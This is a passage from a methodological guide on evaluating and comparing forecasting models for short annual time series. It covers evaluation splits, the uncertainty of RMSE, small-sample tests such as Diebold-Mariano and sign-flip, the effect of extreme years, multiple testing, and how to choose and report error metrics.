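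Models are likely to be biased, especially when they lag behind a trend in the series. An extreme year is also a serious risk. If recessions, droughts or similar shocks occur independently and once in fifteen years on average, an eight-year evaluation sample has a 42% chance of including at least one. One such year may hardly affect the ranking in a study of a thousand series, but it may decide which model wins on RMSE in a single short series.

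Direct evidence on single series is scarce. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) scored forecasting methods on a marketplace's total and on its individual buyers. On the total, changing the metric from WAPE to RMSSE moved the baseline method from second to first. The ranking changed more between the total and the individual buyers, a reversal the paper attributes to the level of aggregation rather than the metric.

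A more decisive study would take several hundred annual series, each at least forty years long, and forecast them one year ahead from a rolling origin. For each series, the researchers would use the first ten forecasts to choose a model by each metric, then score the chosen models on later years. They would count how often the chosen model changed when they switched metrics but kept the same ten years, and how often it changed when they kept the metric but used a different ten years. If changing the years changed the model as often as changing the metric did, the choice of years would matter at least as much as the choice of metric.

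The study would also need to measure how much worse forecasts are when the metric used to choose the model doesn't match the error the user cares about. For a user who cares about squared error, the researchers would compare the MSE, on later data, of the model chosen by MAPE and the model chosen by MSE. They would repeat this for other losses and report the results separately for cases with values near zero, skewed outcomes, biased models or an extreme year.

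## What a few dozen annual observations can show

An analyst with a single annual series has to choose a model based on very few forecast errors. If the series has thirty values and the analyst fits the models to the first twenty, only ten years remain for scoring one-year-ahead forecasts. The model that scores best may depend on what happened in those ten years.

### Splitting thirty years

With a fixed origin, the analyst forecasts years 21 to 30 from the end of year 20. This gives ten errors, but only one for each horizon from one year to ten. Hewamalage and colleagues add that these errors may reflect the phase of the business cycle in those years. A rolling origin moves the forecast date forward one year at a time, from the end of year 20 to the end of year 29, which gives ten errors one year ahead, nine errors two years ahead and six errors five years ahead.

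At each new date, the analyst can refit the model to all the data so far (an expanding window) or only to a fixed number of recent years (a rolling window). Hewamalage and colleagues consider the expanding window a good choice for short series. A rolling window drops the oldest years, which helps if the series behaved differently then, but a series of twenty values is seldom long enough to lose any. Hewamalage and colleagues also accept ordinary cross-validation for models that use only the series' own past values. This method holds out randomly chosen years in turn and fits the model to the rest. It uses the data more fully, but is valid only if the model's successive errors are uncorrelated.

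The starting date for the forecasts involves a trade-off. An early start means fitting the first models to very few values, and a late start leaves few errors to compare. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors*, observe that researchers often use two-thirds of the data or more for fitting, usually without giving a reason. A free choice also lets a researcher try several splits and keep the most flattering one. They propose starting as early as the models allow and giving the early errors less weight:

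$$\text{weighted MSE}=\sum w_t e_t^2,\qquad w_t\propto\frac{1}{\text{Var}(e_t)}$$

The weights add up to one. For a regression with five independent, normally distributed predictors, the error variance is about 2.9 times the variance of the scatter around the true relation after ten years of data and 1.5 times after twenty, so an error from year 11 would get about half the weight of one from year 21. In simulations with small samples, this weighting picked the correct model considerably more often than the usual split did. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the weights are optimal, and their formula for the variance assumes that the model is correct.

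Starting after year 10 instead of year 20 would double the number of errors to 20, but half of them would come from models fitted to only 10 to 19 values. The analyst's next forecast will use 30, so the early errors can make a complicated model look worse than it would be with all 30.

Forecasts several years ahead provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts, because the periods they cover overlap. An unexpected shock in year 23 affects the errors of both a forecast made in year 20 for year 25 and one made in year 21 for year 26. If the series is a random walk, the naive forecast's five-year error is the sum of five yearly shocks. Successive errors share four of those shocks, so their correlation is 0.8. If the shocks are normally distributed, the six five-year errors in the example contain about as much information about MSE as two independent errors.

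Monthly data can have the same problem. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) scores 204 forecasts of American inflation twelve months ahead, but they cover only 17 separate years.

### How precise an RMSE is

Suppose the errors are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². Each squared error then has a mean of σ² and a standard deviation of √2 σ², so the MSE of *n* errors has a standard error of √(2/*n*) times its true value. Taking the square root roughly halves the relative error, so the relative standard error of RMSE is about

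$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}}$$

| Number of errors | Relative standard error of RMSE | 95% interval for the true value, as a multiple of the measured RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 0.68 to 1.92 |
| 10 | 22% | 0.70 to 1.75 |
| 20 | 16% | 0.77 to 1.44 |
| 40 | 11% | 0.82 to 1.28 |

Model A's RMSE of 1.70 over eight years is therefore compatible with a true value from 1.15 to 3.25. Reducing the standard error to 5% would take 200 years of forecasts.

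These figures are too low if large errors are more common than the normal distribution implies, because squaring gives those errors so much weight. Under the Laplace distribution, the relative standard error is about 40% with eight errors and 25% with twenty.

Comparing two models on the same years can be more precise than this suggests. A drought or a recession usually raises both models' errors, so part of the chance variation cancels out in the difference between them. More of it cancels when the two sets of errors move together closely.

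### How large an improvement has to be

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, asked how much lower one model's MSE has to be before chance is an unlikely explanation. He simulated a million pairs of error series from equally accurate models and recorded the MSE ratio that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. All the errors had a true mean of zero, so this was essentially a ratio of variances. The table gives some of his results for normally distributed errors.

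| Correlation between the two models' errors | Correlation from one period to the next | 10 periods | 20 periods | 40 periods | 80 periods | 160 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.18 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.77 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.84 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.16 |

With ten forecasts and moderately correlated errors, the worse model's MSE has to be almost three times the better one's for the difference to be statistically significant. With twenty forecasts, it has to be about twice as large. Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction in MSE typically needs more than 100 observations to be significant at the 5% level.

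He sometimes treats a ratio of 1.45 as a 45% reduction, but it means the better model's MSE is only 31% lower. His conclusion still holds when we convert the ratios correctly. A 20% reduction corresponds to a ratio of 1.25, which is significant at 160 observations if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is 0.9, somewhat more than 40 observations are enough, as long as successive errors are independent.

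One of Ashley's real examples uses 96 quarterly forecasts of the growth of the Dow Jones share index, whereas most annual series have fewer than 96 values in total. A simple statistical model had an MSE 16% lower than a forecast of no change, but a significance test gave a p-value of 0.06, meaning a 6% probability of a difference at least this large if the two were equally accurate. Against a forecast of constant growth, the same model's MSE was 8% lower and the p-value was 0.22.

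The table behind Ashley's threshold assumes unbiased forecasts, so it may not apply to the running example, where most of model B's squared error comes from bias and the variances of the two models' errors are almost equal. B's MSE is 4.5 times model A's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.96, so the difference would otherwise seem to pass the threshold easily.

Bias is easier to detect because, as Ashley notes, estimating a mean takes far less data than estimating a variance. B's mean error is 3.25, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 4.6 if the years are independent and the errors roughly normal. Eight years are therefore enough to show that B forecasts too low, but they give only a rough estimate of either model's RMSE.

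### The Diebold-Mariano test

In 1995, the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed testing the loss differentials directly. Each year's differential here is forecast B's squared error minus forecast A's, so a positive value means A did better that year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's squared error | 9 | 16 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
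| A's squared error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss differential | 8 | 15 | 8 | −16 | 3 | 15 | 24 | 24 |

The mean loss differential, $\bar d$, is 10.125, which is the difference between the two MSEs. The test divides it by its estimated standard error:

$$DM=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d}{\hat\omega}$$

For forecasts one year ahead, $\hat\omega$ is the standard deviation of the loss differentials, which is 12.12 here, dividing by *n*. The statistic is √8 × 10.125 / 12.12, or 2.36. In a large sample, two equally accurate models would produce a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 5% of the time, so A seems significantly better.

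The cut-off of 1.96 treats the standard deviation as if it were known, but eight numbers give only a rough estimate of it. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction that has become routine. It shrinks the statistic and uses the wider cut-offs of Student's t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom:

$$DM^*=DM\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

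With *n* = 8 and *h* = 1, the square root is 0.935, so the statistic falls to 2.21. The cut-off for 7 degrees of freedom is 2.365, so the difference between A and B is no longer significant at the 5% level.

The sign-flip test avoids estimating a standard error. If the two models are equally good, A's and B's errors in any year could just as well have been swapped, which would only change the sign of that year's loss differential. The test goes through every combination of signs and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. According to *Multiple testing* (2026), Ronald Fisher invented the test and applied it to data collected by Charles Darwin. The paper gives the number of combinations for Darwin's full dataset as 32,768, a very slow calculation in Fisher's time.

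Eight years have only 256 combinations of signs, and 20 of them give a total at least as far from zero as the observed 81, so the p-value is 20/256, or 0.078. The sign test is even simpler. It ignores the size of the differentials and counts how often each model was closer. A was closer in seven of the eight years.

| Test on the running example | Statistic | 5% cut-off | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
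| Diebold-Mariano, uncorrected | 2.36 | 1.96 | 0.018 |
| Diebold-Mariano, corrected | 2.21 | 2.365 | 0.063 |
| Sign-flip | | | 0.078 |
| Sign test | | | 0.070 |

The difference is significant only under the uncorrected test, which is the least reliable of the four when there are eight observations. The other three tests give similar p-values, so the choice among them matters little here.

According to *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), the sign-flip test keeps false rejections at the intended rate in samples of any size if the differentials have a symmetric distribution, though the rate tends to be lower in very small samples. With five years of data, there are only 32 combinations of signs. Even if one model does better every year, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test can't reach the 5% level.

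Döhrn (2019), in *Comparing Forecast Accuracy in Small Samples*, recommends permutation tests for annual economic forecasts. He compared five spring forecasts of German growth for the eight years from 2011 to 2018. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were significantly less accurate than the European Commission's and the German government's in the permutation test, on both absolute and squared errors. No difference was significant at the 5% level in the corrected Diebold-Mariano test. In his simulations with 8 to 14 years, the permutation test based on absolute errors detected differences most often, followed by the one based on squared errors and then the Diebold-Mariano test.

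His simulations made one forecaster worse by adding a constant to every error. The ranking of the tests may differ when the worse forecaster is only more erratic. In the running example, the corrected Diebold-Mariano test has a slightly lower p-value than the sign-flip test. Because the sign-flip test flips each year separately, it also assumes that the loss differentials are independent from year to year, so it is unsuitable for overlapping forecasts.

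All these tests treat the forecasts as given, as they are in surveys. Forecasts from fitted models also contain estimation uncertainty, which can change the distribution of the test statistic, especially when one model is a special case of the other. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, explain that the Diebold-Mariano test remains valid as a comparison of whole forecasting methods, including how they estimate their coefficients. This assumes a fitting window of limited length, so the justification for the test is weaker with an expanding window, which most short series require.

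### Tests for forecasts several years ahead

When forecasts overlap, a good year for one model tends to continue into the next, so the mean loss differential is less certain than its yearly variation suggests. Diebold and Mariano allow for this by adding covariances between nearby years to the variance:

$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the loss differentials and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differentials *j* years apart. In a short series each covariance comes from only a few pairs of years, so the estimate is poor.

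Coroneo and Iacone (2015), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, simulated equally accurate forecasts and counted how often a test at the 5% level wrongly found a difference. Their alternative, fixed-smoothing, uses wider cut-offs to allow for error in the variance estimate. The last column below shows one version of it.

| Number of earlier periods that affect each error | Original test, 40 forecasts | Original test, 120 forecasts | Fixed-smoothing test, 40 forecasts |
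|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 19.6% | 8.6% | 4.9% |

With 40 forecasts and long-lasting dependence, the original test gave false positives almost 20% of the time. The fixed-smoothing test's rate stayed close to the intended 5%.

Coroneo and Iacone (2020) compared professional forecasts of American unemployment with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. For the current quarter, the original statistic was 2.83, which seems clearly significant. But the loss differentials had a correlation of 0.67 from one quarter to the next, which the original formula ignores at the shortest horizon. The version that allowed for this correlation gave 1.81, which is not significant even at the 10% level.

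The variance estimate can even be negative, because the covariances can add up to a large negative number, and then the test statistic can't be computed. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts six periods ahead, and more than 40% of the time with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which automatically counts as a significant difference. In some of the simulations, a test at the 10% level then gave false alarms almost half the time.

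Harvey and colleagues recommend the corrected Diebold-Mariano test for forecasts one period ahead, where it was the most likely to detect real differences. For longer horizons, they prefer a fixed-smoothing test that estimates the variance from the *m* slowest cycles in the loss differentials and uses a t distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom. Their usual rule sets *m* to the cube root of the number of forecasts, rounded down, so ten forecasts give *m* = 2 and a cut-off of 2.776.

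The analyst still has to choose *m* or a similar setting. *ForeComp* (2026), which describes software for these tests, warns that reasonable settings can lead to different decisions in a short sample. Using fewer cycles reduces the risk of false alarms but makes it harder to detect a real difference.

### One extreme year

A very large loss differential in one year can lower the Diebold-Mariano statistic, even when it favors the model that is already ahead. Suppose model B had forecast 21 for year 4, when the actual was 1. Its squared error that year would be 400, and the loss differential would be 384 instead of −16. Model A would then be closer in all eight years, and its lead in MSE would grow from 10 to 60. But the uncorrected statistic would fall from 2.36 to 1.39, because the extreme year raises the standard deviation by a larger factor than the mean.

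If one differential *D* is so large that the others hardly matter, the mean is *D*/*n* and the standard deviation is $D\sqrt{n-1}/n$. The statistic is then

$$DM=\frac{\sqrt n\,(D/n)}{D\sqrt{n-1}/n}=\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}}$$

This value is 1.07 for eight years and approaches 1 as the sample grows. With the small-sample correction, it is exactly 1. The usual cut-offs are higher, so the test can't reject the null hypothesis, however large *D* becomes.

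Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, proved a general version of this result, which also allows for dependence between periods. They illustrated it by comparing professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter growth in nominal US GDP with a forecast of zero growth, which should be easy to beat.

| Period | RMSE, forecasters | RMSE, zero growth | Ratio | Diebold-Mariano statistic |
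|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2019 | 0.37 | 1.66 | 0.22 | −7.27 |
| 2000 to the third quarter of 2020 | 0.59 | 3.77 | 0.16 | −1.92 |

A negative statistic favours the forecasters. They did especially well relative to the benchmark during the pandemic, so adding three quarters of 2020 improved their RMSE ratio. But adding those quarters also made the result statistically insignificant, because the statistic no longer exceeded the cut-off of 2.03 in absolute value.

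Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving such short periods out of the main comparison and testing them separately. The main test then compares the models in ordinary times, and one exceptional event can't hide a consistent difference between them. Ashley gives another reason to be suspicious of samples with an outlier, using a 2000 study in which Robledo, Zapata and McCracken compared two models of the American wheat market. In forecasts of domestic consumption over 16 quarters, one model had a 19% lower MSE. The difference seemed clearly significant, but both models had made an enormous error in the same quarter. Without that quarter, the MSE was still 15% lower, but the median p-value from Ashley's resampling test rose to 0.08. He argues that tests of MSE make little sense when one observation plainly comes from a different distribution from the rest.

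Dropping such years may exclude the ones users care about most. Iacone and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of catastrophic error is higher in crises. In the running example, leaving out year 4, the only year in which A failed, would raise the corrected statistic from 2.21 to 4.52 and make A the clear winner. An analyst who decides which years are exceptional after seeing the errors can therefore influence the result. Dropping a year also changes the conclusion from "A is more accurate" to "A is more accurate in years without a crash".

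Testing the exceptional year separately is hard with annual data. One of Iacone and colleagues' tests checks whether the loss differential in the crisis is more extreme than those in normal periods. With seven normal years, an ordinary eighth year has a one-in-eight chance of being the most extreme. The test therefore needs about nineteen normal years to work at the 5% level.

A long record doesn't help much if the models differ only in rare events. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) shows this for forecasts that give a range of values. These are penalized for the width of the range and again if the outcome falls outside it. As long as no outcome does, the narrower range always scores better, and it can come out ahead in a Diebold-Mariano test even if it is much too narrow. The number of outcomes outside the range therefore matters more than the number of forecasts. By the same reasoning,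 thirty years with two recessions give only two observations of how well a model forecasts in a recession.

### Many models and many metrics

The tests above assume a single planned comparison. If an analyst tests ten models that are each as good as the benchmark, using independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With twenty models it is 64%. Tests on the same years are rarely independent, so the true figures are usually lower, but still well above 5%.

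Choosing the model with the lowest error out of many also makes it look more accurate than it is. Suppose ten models have the same true RMSE and independent normal errors. After eight years, the lowest of their ten measured RMSEs will typically be almost 40% below the true value.

Döhrn's other example shows how hard such results are to interpret. He compared eight forecasters' December predictions of American growth for 2008 to 2018, a total of 28 pairs. The permutation test on absolute errors found differences at the 10% level in five pairs, four of them in favour of the same forecaster. If all eight had been equally good, chance would have produced about three such pairs on average. Agyekum and Obese made 36 comparisons between models that used data as first published and models that used later revisions. They report a general lack of significance, with one exception that had a p-value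 of 0.097, which is unremarkable among 36 tests.

A simple correction for multiple tests is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, so that ten tests at an overall level of 5% each need a p-value below 0.005. With eight annual forecasts, a sign-flip test can't produce a p-value that low. Its minimum is 2/256, or 0.0078, which allows at most six comparisons. Trying several metrics, starting dates or horizons and reporting the most favourable result has the same effect as trying more models, but readers can't correct for unreported attempts.

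### What a non-significant result means

Two models can differ in accuracy even when a test comparing them gives a p-value above 0.05. Sitaula and Opitz, who found no neural network more accurate than the naive forecast of the S&P 500, also tested averages of several networks' forecasts. The naive forecast still had a slightly lower RMSE, but the Diebold-Mariano statistics, 1.35 and 1.15, were too small to be significant at the 5% level. They attribute this to a lack of statistical power, even with 966 trading days. The results still provide no evidence that the networks improve on repeating the last price.

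An interval is more informative than the p-value alone. In the running example, the corrected test gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.7 to 21 for B's MSE minus A's. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, or with an advantage for A twice as large as the one observed. The interval includes at most a small advantage for B, though this applies to future years only if they resemble these eight.

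Eight years of forecasts are also too few to detect an advantage of this size reliably. If A's true advantage were as large as the observed one, relative to its variation from year to year, a corrected test would detect it slightly less than half the time, assuming normal and independent loss differentials. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about fifteen years of forecasts.

Someone who needs a forecast for next year can't wait that long. If squared error reflects their losses and the two models cost the same to run, A is still the better choice, because a non-significant advantage for A gives no reason to choose B. The weak evidence matters more if they already use B and switching would be expensive.

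## Choosing and reporting metrics for a short annual series

An analyst who calculates several metrics first could then report only those that favour one model, such as MAPE and r, which favour B in the running example. It is safer to make all the choices in a fixed order before calculating any errors.

### The order of the choices

The choice of metric should start with the decision the forecast supports, because that determines which errors matter. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) reports that Holt-Winters, a standard smoothing method, had an RMSE of 5.34 million when it forecast day by day and 12.62 million when it forecast month by month. Yet the daily version's cumulative error over the planning period was 426%, against 19% for the monthly version. Annual forecasts can also have small errors each year that add up to a large one. The one-year error matters for setting next year's budget,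 while the cumulative error matters for planning a reservoir meant to last for decades.

The decision also determines what to forecast, perhaps the mean if forecasts have to add up, or a high quantile if shortages cost more than surpluses. Armstrong would not adjust forecasts for unequal costs. He wants forecasters to supply unbiased forecasts with good prediction intervals, and planners to weigh the costs. That works if the planner receives the interval too. If the planner receives only one number, someone has to choose the quantile beforehand.

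Next, the analyst picks one primary metric that suits the target and writes it down. Armstrong supports fixing criteria in advance with a study he ran with Collopy. They asked 17 business students whether they would confirm a nominee to the US Supreme Court, and eight said yes and seven no. The students then gave a median of 13% as the highest risk they would accept of choosing someone who lies under oath, but a median of 45% as this nominee's risk. Another 46 students, who had not voted first, put the nominee's risk at 92%. The study was small and did not involve forecasting, but an analyst who already prefers a model may judge its errors just as leniently.

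The third step is to check the series for zeros, changes of sign, a trend and extreme years. The analyst can still change the primary metric after this check without favouring either model, as long as the check uses only the fitting data. For percentage errors, it helps to compare the smallest plausible value with the average yearly change. If both are 2.5, the naive forecast will typically miss a year with that value by about 100%. The smallest plausible value may be lower than any in the fitting data, since the first slump may come later.

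The fourth step is to choose a benchmark. The naive forecast suits a series that wanders, the drift method suits one with a trend, and the historical average suits one that returns to a stable level. The method people use now can also be the benchmark. The benchmark should use the same data as the models. Armstrong describes a 1990 study whose model used 28 observations while its rival used only two.

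Secondary measures, such as bias and the gap between RMSE and MAE, come last and only help explain the result. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* reports two error measures, treating agreement between them as evidence and disagreement as a warning. On a single short series, disagreement is more informative than agreement, because MAE and RMSE usually rank the same model first even when neither model is better.

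### Matching metrics to the series

Hewamalage and colleagues give a checklist that rates about twenty metrics, or groups of metrics, against data features such as trends and outliers. The table below combines this checklist with Armstrong's principles and the problems described in earlier sections. "Ratio" means the model's RMSE or MAE divided by the same metric for the benchmark over the same years.

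| Feature of the series | Suitable | Unsuitable, or misleading alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always far above zero, with a steady level | RMSE, MAE, MAPE, WAPE | r |
| Zeros or values near zero | RMSE, MAE, ratio | MAPE, symmetric MAPE, log ratio |
| Mostly zeros | RMSE | MAE, MASE, WAPE, MAPE |
| Changes of sign, or an arbitrary zero | RMSE, MAE, ratio | Any percentage error, log ratio |
| Trend | RMSE, MAE, ratio to the drift method | r of levels, WAPE, RMSE divided by the mean |
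| Wandering level | RMSE, MAE, ratio to the naive forecast | r of levels |
| Growth to many times the starting level | MAPE or log ratio, if proportional errors matter | RMSE, if the latest years should not dominate |
| Sudden change of level | Ratio | MASE compared with 1 |
| Extreme year that matters to users | RMSE, with every year's error | Median errors |
| Extreme year that does not matter | MAE | RMSE, and MAPE if the year was low |
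| Skewed outcomes | The metric that matches the target | Several metrics treated as equal tests |

A metric can pass such a checklist and still be a poor choice. Hewamalage and colleagues mark only one percentage error as suitable for every feature, the modified symmetric MAPE, which replaces small divisors with a fixed number. In their longer discussion, they call it ad hoc and say that researchers often disapprove of it because it has no theoretical foundation. It passes because it rarely breaks down, but it may not measure anything a user needs to know.

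The two sources disagree most openly about RMSE. Armstrong lists "Do not use Root Mean Square Error" among his principles, while Hewamalage and colleagues accept it for every feature except outliers. Armstrong's evidence comes from comparisons across many series, and the full wording of his principle covers only those. But his objection that squaring exaggerates mistakes and outliers in the data also applies to a single series. It is a good reason to check how much one year affects the result, but not to drop RMSE when large errors do disproportionate harm.

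They also differ on errors relative to a benchmark, which Armstrong recommends because they allow for how hard a series is to forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues consider them unsuitable for series that have trends or resemble random walks, because the benchmark's errors become so large that any model looks good. They have in mind a naive or average forecast made from a single fixed date, which falls further behind every year. A naive forecast with a rolling origin is never more than a year behind, and the drift method allows for most of a steady trend. Relative errors therefore seem safe for one-year-ahead forecasts, and Hewamalage and colleagues call comparison with the naive forecast essential on a random walk.

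Armstrong suggests symmetric MAPE as a correction for MAPE's bias toward low forecasts, although in his small test with Collopy a median version was slightly less reliable than the median relative error. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that symmetric MAPE may favour models that forecast slightly too high. MAE avoids both problems, so symmetric MAPE is rarely necessary for a single series.

### When to add MAPE and r

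MAPE is a reasonable addition if readers expect it and every actual value is well above zero. The report should show it with the smallest actual value, the MAPE without that year, and the bias. If the software skipped any years with zeros, the report should also give how many. *Foundation or Formula?* similarly gives, next to each average, the percentage of its simulated series for which MAPE is undefined.

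Correlation is worth adding if users care about the timing of rises and falls. For a series that drifts, the correlation should be calculated on changes. Readers also need the bias, the spread of the forecasts relative to the actuals, and an interval for the correlation. Armstrong would leave out R², even for held-out years. One of his reasons is a 1961 study in which Ames and Reiter took 25-year series from American historical statistics and regressed each on two to six others chosen at random. The unrelated series usually accounted for more than half the variance.

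The report should not lead with a percentage error or a correlation, because both are very easy to compare. Armstrong cites a 1974 study by Slovic and McPhillamy, which concluded that people give too much weight to easily compared measures, even when they believe those measures hardly matter.

### What a report should contain

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts, *n*, and their horizon | Eight one-year forecasts are weak evidence, and reveal little about five-year forecasts |
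| Dates of the evaluation sample | Readers can check whether it included a recession or a drought |
| Splitting scheme | Errors from a fixed origin and a rolling origin are not comparable |
| Primary metric, in the units of the data | Readers can judge what a typical miss would cost them |
| Its ratio to the benchmark's value for the same years | An error of 2 may be good for one series and poor for another |
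| Bias, with its sign convention | A steady shortfall may be correctable |
| Error for every year | Readers can calculate other metrics and spot unusual years |
| Interval or test for the difference between models | The ranking may be due to chance |
| Number of models, settings and metrics tried | The best of many attempts looks better than it is |

*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* recommends that researchers state the time span of the validation, the number of models considered at each stage, the justification for the metric, and whether they were blind to the validation data. Someone who has followed an annual series for years can rarely claim to have been blind to it.

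The last item in the table should include repeated runs of the same model. Sitaula and Opitz trained simple neural networks of six sizes, 30 times each. The best of the 180 runs had an RMSE of 52.99 on the S&P 500, just below the naive forecast's 53.16, but the average for every size was above 56. They estimate that smoothing the actuals before scoring, leaving out the naive forecast, and reporting only the best run could together turn an RMSE of about 55 into a published one of about 34.

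The test should also use the same loss as the primary metric. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, two methods had a lower average RMSSE than the company's own method but were significantly worse in a Diebold-Mariano test on absolute errors.

### Leaving out one year at a time

A simple check for a short series is to drop each year in turn and recalculate the metrics. The forecasts stay the same, so this takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. The last row below gives the range of results when one year other than year 4 is dropped.

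| Years scored | RMSE, A | RMSE, B | MAPE, A | MAPE, B | r, A | r, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1.70 | 3.61 | 57.6% | 26.2% | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Without year 4 | 1.00 | 3.85 | 8.7% | 29.9% | 0.982 | 0.993 |
| Without one other year | 1.77 | 3.36–3.78 | 64.1–65.0% | 25.1–26.3% | 0.985–0.994 | 0.996–0.997 |

A has the lower RMSE whichever year is left out. B has the lower MAPE unless year 4 is left out, when A's is much lower, so B's lead on MAPE is due entirely to the slump. B has the higher r in every case, but r does not measure its shortfall. The check can show that a result depends on one year, but not that a metric measures the wrong thing.

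The benchmark needs the same check, because the slump also inflated the naive forecast's errors. Without year 4, B's RMSE rises from 78% to 99% of the naive forecast's, and without years 4 and 5 it exceeds the naive forecast's (4.08 against 3.11). A beats the naive forecast comfortably either way.

The figures without year 4 should not replace the full results. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* describes the "forecaster's dilemma", in which scoring only cases chosen by their outcome can reward poor forecasts. A forecaster could score well by predicting a slump every year if only slumps counted, or by ignoring the risk if only normal years counted. The paper therefore also reports RMSE for all events. A further comparison uses cases in which two weather models both predicted a record, which avoids the dilemma because the selection doesn't depend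 on what happened. In the running example, both models predicted a fall only in years 3 and 4. B has the lower RMSE in those two years (2.12 against 2.92), but two forecasts are far too few to show that it is better at predicting falls.

### A results paragraph for the running example

Suppose the analyst chose RMSE in advance and compared only these two models with the naive forecast. The analyst might report the results as follows, alongside the table of yearly errors.

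> Models A and B forecast each of years 1 to 8 one year ahead (n = 8). RMSE, the primary metric chosen in advance, was 1.70 for A, 3.61 for B and 4.62 for the naive forecast, so A's RMSE was 37% of the naive forecast's and B's was 78%. B's forecasts were too low by 3.25 on average (95% interval 1.9 to 4.6), while A's were too high by 0.4. A was closer in every year except year 4, when it missed a slump that B forecast exactly. B's mean squared error was 10.1 higher than A's, with a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 21 (corrected Diebold-Mariano test, p = 0.06). A was more accurate in this sample, but eight years do not rule out equal accuracy, and one slump is almost no evidence about which model would forecast the next one better. MAPE was 57.6% for A and 26.2% for B, but without year 4, when the actual value was 1, it was 8.7% for A and 29.9% for B.

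The paragraph's firmest claim is that B forecasts too low, and even its interval assumes that the years are independent. The paragraph doesn't call A's lead "significant at the 10% level", because an analyst who picks the level after seeing the p-value can make many results sound significant. It also leaves out r, because interpreting it would take several more figures and it would not affect the choice.

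### When the evidence cannot separate the models

If two models have similar errors, the simpler one is usually the better choice. Hewamalage and colleagues accept simplicity and computing requirements as reasons to choose among methods that a test cannot distinguish. Kolassa (2024), in *Beyond accuracy*, argues that accuracy is harder to measure than people believe, so ease of interpretation, robustness and running costs deserve more weight. Sparse data are another reason to prefer a simple model. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2026), in *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity*, forecast new enrolments at a university from 19 annual values, and note that the naive forecast outperforms richer models on data this sparse unless those models have credible outside information.

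This rule needs a limit, because a test on eight years will often miss even a large difference. If B were the simpler model in the running example, its simplicity would hardly justify an RMSE more than twice as high. The rule makes more sense if the two RMSEs are 1.70 and 1.75.

Another option is to average the forecasts. If two unbiased models have the same error variance, σ², and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of the average is

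$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

Averaging therefore reduces RMSE by 13% when ρ is 0.5, but by less than 3% when it is 0.9. If two unbiased models differ in accuracy, their average beats the better one only when the worse model's RMSE is less than about 30% higher at a ρ of 0.5, or 5% higher at 0.9. In the running example, the average of A and B has an RMSE of 2.14, which is worse than A's but much better than B's. Averaging thus limits the loss from choosing the worse model, even when it doesn't beat the better one. It helps little if the forecasts are nearly the same. When Sitaula and Opitz averaged ten training runs of the same network, RMSE fell from about 54 by only 0.16 points for one network and 0.26 for another.

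Similar series can provide more evidence. Armstrong suggests choosing a method for forecasting car sales in one country by testing the candidates on car sales in other countries as well. Five countries with eight forecasts each give 40 errors, but recessions often hit several countries at once, so the errors can be correlated. If the loss differentials for the same year have a correlation of 0.5 between countries, the 40 differentials contain about as much information as 13 independent ones. Armstrong also suggests forecasting backwards, using recent data to "predict" earlier years. He did this for sales of photographic goods in 17 countries, and the forecasts six years back were about as accurate as those six years ahead.

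Pooling can also help with fitting. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, two neural networks trained on all the customers together ranked first and second of 25 methods for individual customers. But three tree-based models trained the same way ranked 16th to 18th, so pooling alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. The study also had monthly data on 1,887 customers, which is much more data than a short annual series provides.

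Someone with a single annual series can instead use a model already trained on many other series. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues found that such models, given outside information such as Google search data, were competitive with classical methods without further training. The benefit depended on the group of students and the information added. Information can also leak into the evaluation, because the models' training data may include the years being scored. The analyst should therefore find out when the training data end and, if possible, score only later years.
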